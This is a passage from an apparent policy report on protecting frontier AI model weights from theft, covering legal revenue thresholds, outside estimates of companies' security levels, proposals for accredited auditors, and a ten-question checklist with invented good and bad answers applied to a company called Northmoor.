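| White House accord | The six signatories | None reported | Outside auditor and board committee | None |

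Northmoor's public service earns $1.2 million a day, or $438 million a year, which puts the company $62 million below the American revenue threshold. It would still have to protect its weights under European law if it offered its model there. Falling below the American threshold presumably doesn't make the weights any less valuable to a thief.

Developers often write one framework to satisfy several laws. METR (2025) published a template that marks which passages come from the European code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. An outside reviewer can quickly find omissions by comparing a company's framework with a template like this, but the comparison covers only what the company has written down.

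### Outside estimates of security levels

Almost nobody outside the companies has published an estimate of which RAND level they have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She had better access than most outsiders because she co-led the SL5 Task Force, then a group of about 40 people from across the industry. But she gave no evidence for individual companies, and her estimate is now well over a year old.

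Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo, that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, but they don't explain how they know. If they are right about criminals, most companies were still below SL3, which is consistent with Thiergart's guess. Even together, the two estimates are weak evidence, because both are loosely supported and people in this field talk to one another and may be repeating the same impressions.

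Published ratings could improve if more outsiders had access to the evidence. Rosen and Covino propose that the US government accredit independent auditors of frontier developers, and suggest that regulators or government buyers could require an accredited audit. Accreditation would help readers tell a serious audit from a superficial one, but it wouldn't remove the auditor's incentive to please a paying client. An auditor with several frontier developers as clients would also hold details that spies would want.

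An overall rating also hides weak spots, such as a poorly protected copy at a reseller. A useful rating would give the security level of each place that holds the weights, the date of the evidence and the name of whoever did the testing.

### Ten questions to ask of any plan

The good answers below are invented. Several admit a weakness, because a company that has really tested its security will have found some.

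| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which attackers should the plan stop, and which does it exclude? | "Criminal groups and our own engineers. We exclude targeted state attacks because we can't yet stop them." | "Sophisticated threats of all kinds." |
| 2. Who counts as an insider? | "Anyone who can read the weights or touch a machine that runs them: 31 employees and 46 people at partners." | "Our trusted staff." |
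| 3. Where are all the copies? | "Eleven copies at four sites. Last month's search found one we had missed." | "In secure data centres." |
| 4. Do partners' sites get the same tests? | "Two do. The third refused, so we removed our copy." | "Our contracts require high standards." |
| 5. How many protections must fail before a theft succeeds, and what do they share? | "Three. They use separate accounts and software, but two depend on the same supplier." | "We have more than 100 controls." |
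| 6. How long would it take to steal the smallest useful copy, and how soon would you notice? | "At least 30 days. In four tests, we took between two and nine days to notice." | "We monitor our network around the clock." |
| 7. Who tested the defences, where did they start and how far did they get? | "An outside team started with an employee's laptop and copied a third of a dummy file." | "Leading experts regularly test our systems." |
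| 8. Which faults are still open? | "Four of 19. The oldest is five months late, and the testers have rechecked the other 15." | "We have addressed all the findings." |
| 9. What happens if a model becomes dangerous before its protection is ready? | "We stop training it. The head of security can order this alone, and did so in March." | "We will take appropriate measures." |
| 10. Who outside the company can see the evidence and disagree in public? | "An auditor, who publishes a conclusion that we can't edit." | "We value dialogue with stakeholders." |

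A reader who has time for only one question should probably ask the seventh. A company can't answer it well unless it has run a real exercise, and the answer usually shows which attackers and sites the plan covers. If the company says the details are confidential, the reader can ask for just the exercise's starting point and result.

Northmoor tried the checklist on its own plan and gave bad answers to two of the questions. The cloud company that hosts its reseller's copy still refuses to admit testers, and Northmoor's auditor could see the evidence but had no right to publish anything. Northmoor changed the auditor's contract within a week, and the cloud company has until March to admit testers.
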